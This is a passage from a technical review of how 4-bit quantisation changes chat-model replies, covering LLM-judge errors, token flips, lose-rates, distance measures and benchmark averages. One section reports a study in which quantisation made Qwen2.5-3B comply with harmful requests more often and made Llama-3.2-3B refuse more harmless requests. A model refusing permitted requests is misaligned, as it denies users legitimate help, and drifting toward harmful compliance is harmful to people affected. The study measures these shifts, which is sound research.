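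Another question says David has three sisters, each with one brother, and asks how many brothers David has. The answer is none. The 16-bit model said three and got 2 out of 10, while the AWQ copy said one, which is also wrong, and got 10. In the second turn each sister has two brothers, so David has one. The 16-bit model said three again and the AWQ copy said two, and the marks were again 2 and 10. The judge had the reference answers and had explained the first one correctly when it marked the 16-bit reply. Jemin Lee and colleagues point out that the AWQ answers would be right if David were a woman, but the judge didn't apply that reading when it marked the 16-bit model.

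These two questions account for 1.40 points of the AWQ copy's 1.65-point gain in reasoning, the largest in the study. The copy scored 12 more points than the baseline on the riddle, which adds 0.60 to a mean of twenty marks, and 16 more on the question about David, which adds 0.80. More than half of the 1.40 comes from wrong answers that the judge accepted.

The judge also sometimes marks correct answers as wrong. One STEM question asks what happens to a satellite's orbit when its speed decreases, and the reference answer is that the radius and the period both increase. The GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B gave the same answer, but GPT-4 judged that both decrease and scored it 2.

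Even identical replies can get different scores. Janghwan Lee and colleagues give an example in which the user asks for ratings of three smartphones, based on reviews. The 16-bit Mi:dm-7B and its AWQ copy both answered 9.5, 8.5 and 9.5 in the same format, but GPT-4 gave the 16-bit model 3 and the copy 6.

The preference for short answers is surprising because the judges usually favour long ones, a bias that *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) also lists. But on a riddle with one short answer, each extra sentence is another chance to say something wrong. A correction that penalises length would therefore help on some questions and hurt on others.

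The judge may also be unable to distinguish ten levels of quality. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, ELITR-Bench, in which GPT-4's scores out of ten separated only three levels when compared with human scores (1 to 2, 3 to 5, and 6 to 10). Most overall scores for the Llama 3 models are in the top band. In tests by Jemin Lee and colleagues, for example, the original and quantised copies of Llama-3.3-70B both scored above 9 in several categories, and the team could find no meaningful difference by reading the replies.

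### Ties and the lose-rate

Asking the judge to choose between two replies avoids the ten-point scale, but the researcher must then decide how to handle ties. MT-Bench's original rule counts a comparison as a tie unless the same reply wins in both orders of presentation. A baseline and its 4-bit copy tie very often. In an example from Janghwan Lee and colleagues, the question was how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. One model answered five and the other answered two. The correct number is 19, so both were wrong and GPT-4 judged them tied.

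The team wanted to know how closely a quantised model follows its baseline, and a tie between two different wrong answers doesn't show that it does. They therefore dropped the comparisons that GPT-4 called a tie in both orders and kept as ties only those in which the preferred model changed with the order. The choice of rule has a huge effect on the lose-rate, the share of counted comparisons that the baseline wins. For the round-to-nearest copy of Mi:dm-7B in English, the results are:

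| Rule | Copy wins | Ties | Baseline wins | Lose-rate | Baseline's share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janghwan Lee and colleagues | 24 | 6 | 66 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| MT-Bench's original | 18 | 103 | 55 | 0.31 | 0.75 |

The last column leaves out ties, and there the two rules give almost the same result. When GPT-4 picks a winner, it picks the baseline about three times out of four. Under the original rule, GPT-4 rated the baseline clearly better in 31% of comparisons and the copy clearly better in 10%, so a lose-rate of 0.69 doesn't mean that 69% of replies got worse. The original rule is more informative for someone deciding whether to use the copy, because two equally bad answers leave the user no worse off.

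The printed counts contain two unexplained discrepancies. Both models have more wins under the team's rule, although dropping ties shouldn't change the number of wins. Perhaps the rule counts a preference in one order and a tie in the other as a win. The counts under the original rule also add up to 176, but 80 two-turn conversations allow only 160 comparisons.

For the AWQ copy, the lose-rate is 0.58 under the team's rule and 0.26 under the original, but the baseline's share of wins is about two thirds under both. In the team's count, the baseline won 52 times and the copy 28. If the two models were equally good and the comparisons independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about once in a hundred times. The copy's drop in marks out of ten under single grading was within the noise, so the pairwise test detects a difference that single grading can't establish.

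The loss varies by model. The AWQ copy of Vicuna-7B, an English chat model built on Llama 2, lost 47 comparisons and won 39, a difference that could easily be chance. Llama-2-Chat-7B quantised with plain rounding lost 60, won 40 and tied 20. Its lose-rate of 0.50 is worse than parity, because two equal models with that many ties would each have a lose-rate of 0.42.

### First and second turns

Damage could build up over a conversation, because the model reads its own earlier reply before it writes the next one. On this point the two largest studies seem to disagree. Li and colleagues found that for most models quantisation has much the same effect on both turns. Jemin Lee and colleagues write that losses become more noticeable in the second turn. Averaging the changes that each team reports for 4-bit weights removes most of the disagreement:

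| Study and method | Models | First turn | Second turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, RTN | 13 | −0.18 | −0.01 |
| Jemin Lee and colleagues, GPTQ | 12 | −0.23 | −0.29 |
| Jemin Lee and colleagues, AWQ | 12 | −0.12 | −0.02 |

Only GPTQ lowered scores more on second turns than on first turns, and the difference was very small. Much of that difference comes from one model, Llama-2-7B, which lost 0.45 on first turns and 0.97 on second turns.

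Llama-2-13B is a recurring exception. With all three methods, its first-turn score changed by no more than 0.05, while its second-turn score fell by between 0.31 and 0.40. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern when they left the model's weights alone and compressed its key-value cache. With a 4-bit cache, its first-turn score rose from 5.72 to 5.86 and its second-turn score fell from 5.05 to 4.38. With a 3-bit cache, the second-turn score fell further, to 3.85. Two teams found this drop across four kinds of compression, so it is probably a real weakness of that model. Li and colleagues leave open what happens in conversations several turns longer.

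The comparison works only because it uses changes within each study. The 16-bit Llama-2-13B averaged 5.39 in tests by Li and colleagues and 7.05 in tests by Jemin Lee and colleagues, although both used MT-Bench with GPT-4 as the judge. That gap is several times larger than any effect of 4-bit weights on the model's score, so a 4-bit score from one paper can't be compared with a 16-bit score from another.

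### Well-tuned 4-bit weights

The main evidence against a serious loss of chat quality comes from Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (BF16 is a 16-bit number format). They quantised the 8B, 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 and took more care over it than most. They used GPTQ with one scale per 128 weights, clipped the range where that reduced the squared error, and replaced the usual sample text with a better set. For chat, they used Arena-Hard-Auto, in which a language model judges replies to 500 difficult prompts and the score is a win rate in per cent. They ran the test twice for each copy:

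| Model | 16-bit, two runs | 4-bit weights, two runs | Change in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 25.1 and 26.5 | 23.4 and 24.6 | −1.8 |
| 70B | 55.8 and 58.2 | 57.1 and 56.8 | 0.0 |
| 405B | 67.3 and 67.5 | 66.5 and 66.4 | −0.9 |

The paper's summary table swaps the scores of the 4-bit and 8-bit 70B copies, so it lists the 4-bit copy at 56.3. The 95% intervals extend about two to three points either side of each average and overlap for every model, and Kurtić and colleagues conclude that the quantised replies are competitive. This is convincing for the 70B and 405B models, because the two runs of the unchanged 70B model differ by more than any of their losses. For the 8B model, both 4-bit runs scored below both 16-bit runs, and the drop is 7% of the original score. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real loss of that size.

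The same team compared the texts themselves, using greedy decoding. ROUGE-1 measures how many words two texts share, ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words they have in common, and semantic similarity uses a small neural network to compare their meaning. All three run from 0 to 1. For the 4-bit copies and their baselines, the scores are:

| Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Semantic similarity |
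|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| 70B | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| 405B | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.96 |

The 4-bit copies often use different words from their originals but stay on the same subject, and the larger models stay closer to their originals. High similarity is limited evidence of quality, because a reply that wrongly puts a runner in first place instead of second still shares nearly all its words and most of its meaning with the correct one.

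Kurtić and colleagues argue that Jemin Lee and colleagues found GPTQ worse than AWQ because they used poor settings for GPTQ. Their own results support this. On the 8B model, their tuned GPTQ scored 24.0 on Arena-Hard and AWQ scored 22.3, while in Lee and colleagues' MT-Bench tests GPTQ lowered scores four times as much as AWQ on average. They also object that the earlier study had no open-ended test of the 405B model. That was true of an earlier version, but the published version includes MT-Bench results for that model.

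On the large models, the two teams' findings are close. In the MT-Bench study, the scores of the 4-bit copies of Llama-3.1-70B and 405B changed by −0.12 to +0.06 points, well inside the noise. The heavy losses are in Mi:dm-7B, a small model quantised with deliberately coarse scales, and Janghwan Lee and colleagues say that their work doesn't cover fine-grained quantisation with minimal error. Kurtić and colleagues' results therefore don't refute theirs, but they do show that the losses in Mi:dm-7B are a poor guide to how a carefully made copy of a large model will score. Arena-Hard gives a single score per model, so it can't show whether one kind of task got worse while another got better.

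### Other judges and human readers

Nearly all of the MT-Bench scores above come from judges in the GPT-4 family. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) used three others (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma3-27B) to score explanations that Qwen2.5-7B gave for its own answers. For explanations in ordinary prose, all three scored the 16-bit model higher than its 4-bit GPTQ copy, but the size of the gap varied. The coherence score fell from 4.86 to 4.13 with GPT-OSS-120B as judge, but only from 5.00 to 4.86 with DeepSeek-R1. The pattern did not hold for counterfactual explanations, which change the input to show what would have altered the answer. No judge scored the 16-bit model higher on these, and two scored the 4-bit copy higher.

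Direct comparisons by people are rare. Kurtić and colleagues mention that users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous replies, saw almost no loss in the quantised release of Llama-3.1-405B, but that release used 8 bits. In the Nigerian education study, people found the 4-bit replies less complete than the 5-bit and 8-bit ones.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) uses a design that could also work for measuring chat quality. A judge model labels each reply as complying with a harmful request, partly complying, not complying or incoherent. People then label a sample of the replies in pairs, one from each format. They see the two replies in random order, without knowing which format produced each reply or how the judge labelled it. The study samples separately from pairs the judge labelled differently and pairs it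 labelled the same, then weights the human labels to match the full set. Sampling separately matters because the judge's errors affect a comparison most when it labels the two replies differently, as it did over David's brothers. The study's judge is itself a 4-bit quantised copy of Qwen2.5-14B.

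## Tracing a bad reply to a single changed token

Judges find that some 4-bit copies answer worse than their originals, but scores out of ten don't show how small errors in the weights lead to a poor reply. Janghwan Lee and colleagues, who measured the losses in Mi:dm-7B, trace most of the change in a reply to a token flip, the point where the 4-bit copy picks a different token from the 16-bit baseline. There is good evidence that one flip can change the rest of a reply, but much less that the change is usually for the worse.

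### Eight ways to finish a reply

Once the quantised copy chooses a different token from the original model, the two differ in three ways. The rest of the copy's reply builds on that different token. The copy's key-value cache also contains errors, because rounding changed the keys and values of the earlier tokens even though the tokens were the same. And the copy keeps making new rounding errors as it writes. In normal use these differences occur together, so comparing two finished replies can't separate their effects.

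Lee and colleagues separated them by swapping parts between the baseline and 4-bit models. They gave both models 1,000 instructions drawn at random from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions for training chat models. They looked for the first difference within the first 100 tokens of output and saved each model's token and cache at that point. They then restarted the reply from there, choosing which model supplied the token, which supplied the cache and which wrote the rest. These choices give eight combinations, from the ordinary baseline reply to the ordinary 4-bit reply. The team used the overlap score ROUGE-L to measure how far each version had moved from the baseline's reply.

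In one case, only the token comes from the 4-bit copy, and the 16-bit model continues from it with its own clean cache and original weights. Changing that token lowered ROUGE-L more than a disturbed cache or continuing error did, and the four cases with the flipped token diverged most from the baseline. AWQ reduced the effects of the cache and the later errors, but the flipped token still accounted for most of the divergence. The result was similar for a 4-bit copy that the team had trained through knowledge distillation to imitate the baseline's probabilities.

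The design favours the first flip. Even when the baseline's token is kept at the split, the 4-bit copy can flip a later token, which is counted as continuing error, and a later flip has less text left to change. The experiment therefore shows that the first flip has a larger effect than later rounding errors, but not that those errors are harmless.

### When a token flips

Before a model picks a token, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. Suppose token A leads with logit z_A and token B follows with z_B, and rounding adds the errors e_A and e_B. B overtakes A exactly when

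e_B − e_A > z_A − z_B

The right-hand side is the margin, and the left-hand side is how much more the error raises B's logit than the other token's. An error that raises both logits equally doesn't change which token ranks higher, however large it is.

One of the printed examples from Mi:dm-7B shows such a flip. The user asks for at least five safety rules for cyclists, and both versions of the model start with "1." At 16 bits, the next word has a 51.6% probability of being "Wear" and a 35.6% probability of being "Always", so the logit margin is ln(51.6 / 35.6) ≈ 0.37. At 4 bits, the quantisation error reduces this margin to zero: both words have a probability of 44.3%, and the model writes "Always".

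This was probably an exact tie. Such ties are more likely than they seem because BF16 logits can only change in fairly coarse increments. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found the top two tokens exactly tied at about 1% of steps in the median case. When this happens, the software needs a fixed rule to choose between them.

The 16-bit baseline then writes short headings with explanations, such as "Wear a helmet" and "Be visible". The 4-bit copy writes whole sentences, and all five begin with "Always". Only the first "Always" has to come from a flip, because a list tends to continue the way it started. The baseline might have written the same list after the same first word. With random sampling, it would have started with "Always" about one time in three. The copy's advice is mostly as sound as the baseline's, but the list reads awkwardly.

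The model's answer about the circle of fifths shows a larger error. Its seventh word is "musical" at 16 bits and "visual" in the AWQ copy. The baseline gave "musical" a probability of 46.1% and "visual" 14.9%, a logit margin of 1.13, while the copy gave "visual" 32.4% and "musical" 17.4%. The error shifted the difference between the two logits by about 1.75, nearly five times as much as in the cyclist example. Mi:dm's coarse scales can evidently change which word is most likely even when the baseline has a clear favourite.

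Most flips, though, happen where the logit margin, the gap between the top two tokens' scores, is small. This is clearest when the numerical errors are smallest. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, on the same models. With the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, the two formats gave different replies to 59 of 100 mathematics problems. The median margin was about 0.00001 where the replies diverged and 5.9 at matched points in replies that stayed the same. The error accumulated in the model's layers was about equally large in both groups, so the margin determined which tokens flipped.

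Rounding to 4 bits causes larger errors and can flip tokens with wider margins, but the pattern is similar. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) examines a model that answers decision questions. The original gave its top answer a probability below 70% on 16% of the questions, and 86% of the NVFP4 copy's flips occurred on those questions. The copy still flipped 11 of the 18,125 answers on which the original was at least 90% confident.

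When two tokens are nearly tied, the quantisation error is as likely to favour one as the other. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) reports that when the margin was below 0.1, 47% of choices flipped in one W4A4 model and 51% in another. These are diffusion models, which fill in several tokens at a time instead of writing from left to right, but the arithmetic of the margin is the same.

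### From distance to flips

To count flips, researchers let the baseline write a reply and then feed that text to the quantised copy, a procedure called teacher forcing. At each position they check whether the copy's most likely token matches the baseline's. The text is fixed, as it is when measuring perplexity, so a flip can't affect later positions. Deiseroth, Meuer and colleagues (2023), in *Divergent Token Metrics*, proposed measuring the share of tokens that differ and the position of the first one. Both measures take a single pass through the text.

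*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) used this method on a copy of Qwen3-8B at 5.7 bits per weight and found 124 flips in 6,531 tokens, or 1.9%. The rate varied with the text. One ordinary reply had 13 flips in 364 tokens, while a database query had 5 in 446.

Many reports on quantised models give a distance instead of a flip count. The usual one is the KL divergence. At each position, with p for the baseline's probabilities and q for the copy's, it is

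KL = Σ p · log(p / q)

summed over all tokens in the vocabulary, then averaged over positions. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Total variation is simpler:

TV = ½ · Σ |p − q|

This is the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others.

Felicio compared both distances with the flip rate in 802 altered copies of 19 open models. The alterations included round-to-nearest, GPTQ, AWQ, pruning (setting some weights to zero) and random noise. The flip rate was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05 and 95% of the ratios between 0.89 and 1.29. So if an average of 5% of the probability has moved, about 5% of the tokens flip.

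The KL divergence needs a conversion:

flip rate ≈ k · √KL

The number of flips grows with the square root of the KL divergence because a small error in the logits shifts the margin in proportion to its size but raises the KL divergence in proportion to its square. Cutting the KL divergence to a quarter therefore only halves the number of flips. The factor k depends on the model and the text, and ranged from 0.13 to 0.57. Most of this variation comes from averaging the KL divergence over tokens. In mathematics, most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for almost all the divergence, so the same average KL divergence means fewer flips than in ordinary prose. *TempQuant* (2026) likewise finds that flipped tokens are a small share of all tokens but account for most of the KL divergence.

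These relations are measured regularities, but Felicio also proves a limit. If a token flips, the total variation at that position must be at least half the margin in probability. The reason is that the old leader's loss and the new leader's gain must together cover the gap. In the cyclist example the gap was 16.0 percentage points. "Wear" lost 7.2 and "Always" gained 8.8, which closes it exactly. Over a whole text, this gives

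flip rate ≤ F(h) + 2 · TV / h

for any threshold h, where F(h) is the share of positions with a margin below h. The bound is loose. The copies reached a median of only 16% of it, so it can't explain why the ratio is so close to one. Felicio attributes that to how models spread their probabilities, and shows that random noise in the logits produces nearly the same ratio.

The ratio was similar on new material, with some exceptions. In Felicio's preregistered test on code, it was between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight models. In a later test with three new models, Mistral-Nemo's median ratio on code was lower, at 0.91.

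### Why long replies are more exposed

A small flip rate matters little when the answer is one token and a great deal when it is a page. If every token flips with probability f, independently of the others, the chance of at least one flip in n tokens is

1 − (1 − f)^n

At an assumed flip rate of 1% per token, a 200-token reply has an 87% chance of containing a flip, while a one-letter multiple-choice answer has a 1% chance. The next table adds the rate measured for Qwen3-8B and a rough estimate for plain 4-bit rounding.

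| Flip rate per token | 1 token | 20 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (assumed) | 1% | 18% | 87% |
| 1.9% (Qwen3-8B at 5.7 bits) | 2% | 32% | 98% |
| 11% (estimate for 4-bit rounding) | 11% | 90% | over 99.9% |

The estimate in the last row comes from Felicio's results. Rounding to 4 bits gave a median KL divergence of 0.108 nats, and k was about 0.33 on the models' continuations of Wikipedia articles, so the flip rate is about 0.33 × √0.108 ≈ 11%. The rate would be lower for mathematics, but even so, 1% looks low for plain 4-bit rounding.

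However, Felicio found that flips cluster rather than occurring independently, so more replies contain none at the same average rate. If flips always came in adjacent pairs, for example, a 1% rate would give a 200-token reply only a 63% chance of containing any. Flips are also more common at certain words. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer, but They Do Not* (2026) compares a 3-bit AWQ copy with its original on mathematics problems. The two diverged most at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", where the reasoning can change course, and hardly at all in the calculations.

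How much a flip can change also depends on where it falls. At a steady 1% chance of a flip per token, half of all replies have their first flip by token 69, which leaves most of a 200-token reply open to change. A flip in the last sentence can change only that sentence. The formula counts all replies that differ anywhere, including some that differ by only a word.

### A different reply need not be a worse one

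Lee and colleagues did not report judge scores for the eight versions of their replies, and ROUGE-L measures how much a text has changed, not whether it has got worse. In the version with only the flipped token, for example, the unquantised model wrote all the rest of the continuation. Its text is far from the baseline's because the model continued from a different token, not because rounding had damaged its ability to write.

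Switching between 16-bit formats has the same effect. In tests by Du and colleagues, between 49% and 100% of greedy replies changed, depending on the model and the task. For most models, the median first change came between tokens 34 and 50. The changes had little effect on the results. Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical text in both formats for only 26.2% of programming problems, but the two programs either both passed or both failed in 97.6% of cases. On 100 mathematics problems, 9 answers were right only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16.

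Copies with 8-bit weights show this as well. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya gave the same harmful requests to three chat models and their 8-bit copies. Only 7% to 35% of the copies' replies matched the originals word for word. Between 3% and 10% of the judge's labels changed, mostly between complying and refusing, but the changes went in both directions, so the overall rate of harmful replies moved by at most 1.2 points, which is within the noise. A second run of the original model reproduced its replies exactly, so the changes came from the rounding.

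The number of flips is a poor guide to quality. Felicio compared two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B that had nearly the same flip rate on school mathematics problems, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, studied 28 quantised versions of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. Among the 17 closest to the original, KL divergence from it correlated strongly with how many answers changed between right and wrong (0.94), but not with the overall score (0.00).

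Two results on chat quality also suggest that not every flip does harm. Kurtić and colleagues' 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-70B often used different words from the original, yet its win rate on Arena-Hard did not change. On MT-Bench, the average scores for round-to-nearest and AWQ show no pattern of larger losses on second turns than on first turns. Larger second-turn losses would be expected if altered replies were consistently worse.

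Flips can still do harm on balance. A flip replaces the baseline's first choice with a token the baseline ranked lower, which in Felicio's data was its second choice 87% of the time. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) argues that quantisation therefore mostly brings out mistakes the model was already close to making. In its tests of models that use software tools, only 0.18% of the quantised models' failures were new. This would explain why the looping and empty replies of 4-bit copies resemble faults that also occur at 16 bits.

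GPT-4 preferred the AWQ copy of Mi:dm-7B in about a third of the comparisons that had a winner, and the baseline in the rest. Lee and colleagues' remedy, a form of retraining called QDPO, nevertheless treats the baseline's reply as the better one in every pair. That is reasonable if the goal is for the copy to behave like the baseline, but it assumes, without testing, that replies that differ from the baseline's are worse.

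### Real rounding error and random noise

Random noise in the weights flips about as many tokens as quantisation does at the same KL divergence, according to Felicio. The flips from quantisation could still shift a model's behaviour in a particular direction. Refusal is a good place to look for such a shift, because the first few tokens of a reply largely determine whether the model refuses.

Kaya rounded the weights of three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters to 4 bits, in groups of 64, and compared each copy with its original. In one test, Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful replies 6.2 percentage points more often at 4 bits. In another, Llama-3.2-3B complied with harmful requests 10.3 points less often. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test. The judge that scored the replies probably understated the increase for Qwen2.5-3B, which was 19.4 points when measured with human labels,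 though with a 95% interval from 6 to 33.

Llama-3.2-3B did not become better at recognising harm. It also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests that were worded like harmful ones.

To test whether any disturbance of this size would have had the same effect, Kaya extracted the rounding error from each weight matrix and built versions of the two affected models with altered errors. Three versions shuffle the errors within each group. Three replace them with Gaussian noise, scaled to match their size in each row. Others use the real error at half or double strength, or with its sign reversed. The table gives the change from the original model in percentage points, on a different test for each model.

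| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful replies | Llama-3.2-3B, compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding error | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Real error, sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
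| Average of the six random versions | +0.4 | −1.1 |

The random versions of the error have an average effect close to zero, while the effect of the real error grows almost in proportion to its strength. Kaya concludes that each shift depends on the specific rounding error rather than on how the model responds to any disturbance. Reversing the errors moved both models the other way, which fits this conclusion, although neither change is significant by itself.

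The random versions vary widely around their averages, especially for Llama-3.2-3B. One complied 6.5 points more often than the original and another 7.3 points less often. The six versions have a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the real shift is less than two standard deviations from their average. Kaya's confidence intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for the small number of random versions. The results rule out a strong general tendency in either model. They don't establish that rounding error is special, because it could be just another arbitrary change to the weights with its own arbitrary effect.

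In both cases, the results for one 4-bit copy are a poor guide to the results for another. AWQ shifted Qwen2.5-3B by 4.8 points, much like plain rounding, but left Llama-3.2-3B almost unchanged. The Q4_K_M format of llama.cpp shifted neither model significantly. Measuring how well each copy predicts reference text would not have caught the problem either. The version of Llama-3.2-3B with half the rounding error lost only 0.005 nats per token on the original's own harmless replies, but it already complied 5.8 points less often.

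## What accuracy, perplexity and distance measures miss

Most claims that a 4-bit copy matches its original rest on benchmark accuracy or perplexity. Both are easy to measure, but their results can differ from the ratings of a judge that reads the replies, and an average can stay level while one ability fails. Measures of distance from the original detect more of the changes, but they don't show whether a change is an improvement.

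### One model on several measures

Janghwan Lee and colleagues tested their 4-bit copies of Mi:dm-7B on MT-Bench and four accuracy benchmarks. CSQA and MMLU are multiple-choice tests of common sense and general knowledge, while DROP and BBH contain harder problems in mathematics and logic. The team applied QDPO, its retraining method, to copies quantised with round-to-nearest and with AWQ.

| Test | 16-bit baseline | RTN | RTN with QDPO | AWQ | AWQ with QDPO |
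|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 75.16 | 73.87 | 73.11 | 74.75 | 74.29 |
| MMLU | 46.55 | 42.46 | 42.69 | 45.06 | 44.99 |
| DROP | 24.95 | 21.81 | 21.50 | 24.07 | 24.12 |
| BBH | 34.23 | 32.57 | 32.05 | 32.63 | 32.76 |
| MT-Bench | 4.07 | 3.52 | 3.96 | 3.75 | 3.87 |

AWQ recovered about two thirds of the accuracy that round-to-nearest had lost on CSQA and MMLU, but only 42% of the loss on MT-Bench. QDPO, applied to the round-to-nearest copy, recovered 80% of the MT-Bench loss but almost none of the lost accuracy.

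Part of the contrast for AWQ comes from the benchmarks' different scales. Guessing scores about 25% on MMLU, and the lowest possible mark on MT-Bench is 1. Measured from those floors, the model lost 19% of its MMLU score and 18% of its MT-Bench score with round-to-nearest, and 7% and 10% with AWQ. So for these two methods, the MMLU loss was a fair guide to the damage to conversation. It overstated the damage for QDPO, where the retrained round-to-nearest copy was still 18% down on MMLU but only 4% down on MT-Bench.

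Perplexity was even further off. The team measured it on Wikipedia text for English and on textbooks for Korean, and set it beside the lose-rate from the pairwise MT-Bench comparisons:

| Model and language | Measure | 16-bit | RTN | AWQ | QDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mi:dm-7B, English | Perplexity | 13.12 | 15.16 | 14.23 | 15.55 |
| | Lose-rate | – | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Mi:dm-7B, Korean | Perplexity | 5.71 | 6.52 | 5.97 | 6.56 |
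| | Lose-rate | – | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Vicuna-7B, English | Perplexity | 6.78 | 7.53 | 7.34 | 7.36 |
| | Lose-rate | – | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

In English, the QDPO copy of Mi:dm-7B has the worst perplexity of the three copies but the lowest lose-rate. In Korean, AWQ removes two thirds of the rise in perplexity but doesn't lower the lose-rate. Its lose-rate is slightly higher than round-to-nearest's, but with only 78 counted comparisons for AWQ and 91 for round-to-nearest, the difference isn't evidence that AWQ made the Korean replies worse. On Vicuna-7B, perplexity and lose-rate agree.

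Janghwan Lee and colleagues attribute the mismatch to token flips, which change the rest of a reply but affect only one prediction when the text is fixed. Another possible reason is that QDPO trains on chat replies, which can make a model worse at predicting Wikipedia text without making it worse at conversation. Perplexity is therefore less reliable for comparing two copies of a model when only one has had extra training.

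### An average that contains one failed test

Jemin Lee and colleagues tested their models on two sets of six benchmarks, taken from the older and newer versions of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. The older set showed no overall harm from quantisation in Llama-3.1-405B, as the AWQ copy averaged 82.20, 0.31 points above the 16-bit model. On the newer set, the average fell by 5.04 points, and almost all of the fall came from IFEval, which gives the model instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length. The IFEval score dropped from 76.18 to 47.52, while the other five benchmarks lost 0.31 points on average.

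A loss that large probably came from a faulty file or a faulty test run. The GPTQ copy of the same model, also with 4-bit weights, scored 72.90 on IFEval. AWQ changed the IFEval scores of three 70B models by −1.22 to +0.58 points. The 405B AWQ copy also kept its MT-Bench score, which would be surprising if it had lost more than a third of its ability to follow instructions.

The same tables contain another implausible result. On the science test GPQA, the original Llama-3.1-70B scored 16.48, a 4-bit GPTQ copy scored 14.04 and an 8-bit GPTQ copy scored 2.81, even though 8-bit quantisation should lower the score less than 4-bit quantisation does.

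The 405B baseline is uncertain too. In describing its set-up, the team writes that it did not measure the original model's accuracy because the runs would have taken more than 30 days, yet the paper's tables include a row for it. Three copies quantised in different ways all scored between 1.7 and 1.9 points above that row on MMLU, which suggests that the row's figures come from tests run under other conditions. Without MMLU, the AWQ copy's average gain on the older set shrinks to 0.02 points.

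There is better evidence for a smaller loss in instruction-following. IFEval scores fell in every 4-bit GPTQ copy of a Llama model and in eight of the nine AWQ copies, typically by two or three points. In one comparison, the drop cancelled the advantage of a larger model. The 16-bit Llama-2-13B beat the 16-bit 7B on IFEval by 37.45 to 35.31, but both 4-bit copies of the 13B scored below 34. Jemin Lee and colleagues describe the same reversal on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but there the 13B was behind the 7B even before quantisation.

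In small models, the average can also hide a larger drop on questions where the model has to work out an answer than on questions where it chooses one. The AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B lost between one and six points on each multiple-choice test in the older set. On GSM8K, where the model has to write out its working, the score fell from 33.36 to 17.97.

### Answers that flip

Even a level score on one benchmark doesn't mean that the answers are the same. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, count answer flips, which are answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. After quantisation, 60 right answers become wrong and 55 wrong answers become right:

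change in accuracy = (55 − 60) / 1,000 = −0.5 percentage points

answer flips = (55 + 60) / 1,000 = 11.5%

The flip rate counts both right answers that become wrong and wrong answers that become right, which nearly cancel out in the accuracy score. It leaves out wrong answers that change to other wrong answers. Including those would raise the rate by 43% on MMLU and 19% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely ending for a passage.

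Quantisation corrects nearly as many answers as it spoils, which seems odd because three of the four options in each question are wrong. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between the model's top two options. On MMLU, Llama-2-70B's gap averaged 0.76 when its answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so the same rounding error changed wrong answers more easily.

Their figures for the 4-bit GPTQ copy of that model show how the gains and losses nearly cancel. Out of every 1,000 questions, the original answered about 632 correctly and 368 incorrectly. Quantisation changed 3.7% of the right answers, a loss of about 23. It also changed 9.5% of the wrong answers, about 35, and roughly 19 of those became right. Guessing would have corrected only one in three, but the correct option was often the model's second choice. The net loss was about 4 or 5 questions in 1,000, although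 more than 42 answers had switched between right and wrong.

The team measured flips on MMLU and chat quality on MT-Bench for five chat models, each with three kinds of 4-bit copy. The paper labels the third kind, made with the bitsandbytes library, as W4A4. But the library's 4-bit mode stores only the weights at 4 bits and computes in 16 bits, so all three kinds are W4A16.

| Model | Flips, GPTQ | Flips, AWQ | Flips, bitsandbytes | MT-Bench change, GPTQ | MT-Bench change, AWQ | MT-Bench change, bitsandbytes |
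|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 8.26% | 7.50% | 10.65% | −0.36 | −0.36 | −0.06 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.49% | 6.36% | 8.09% | −0.06 | −0.07 | +0.29 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.26% | 4.05% | 5.65% | −0.63 | −0.49 | −0.41 |
| Yi-6B | 9.36% | 7.66% | 10.90% | −0.44 | −0.09 | −0.35 |
| Yi-34B | 7.05% | 4.47% | 7.44% | −0.23 | −0.33 | −0.20 |

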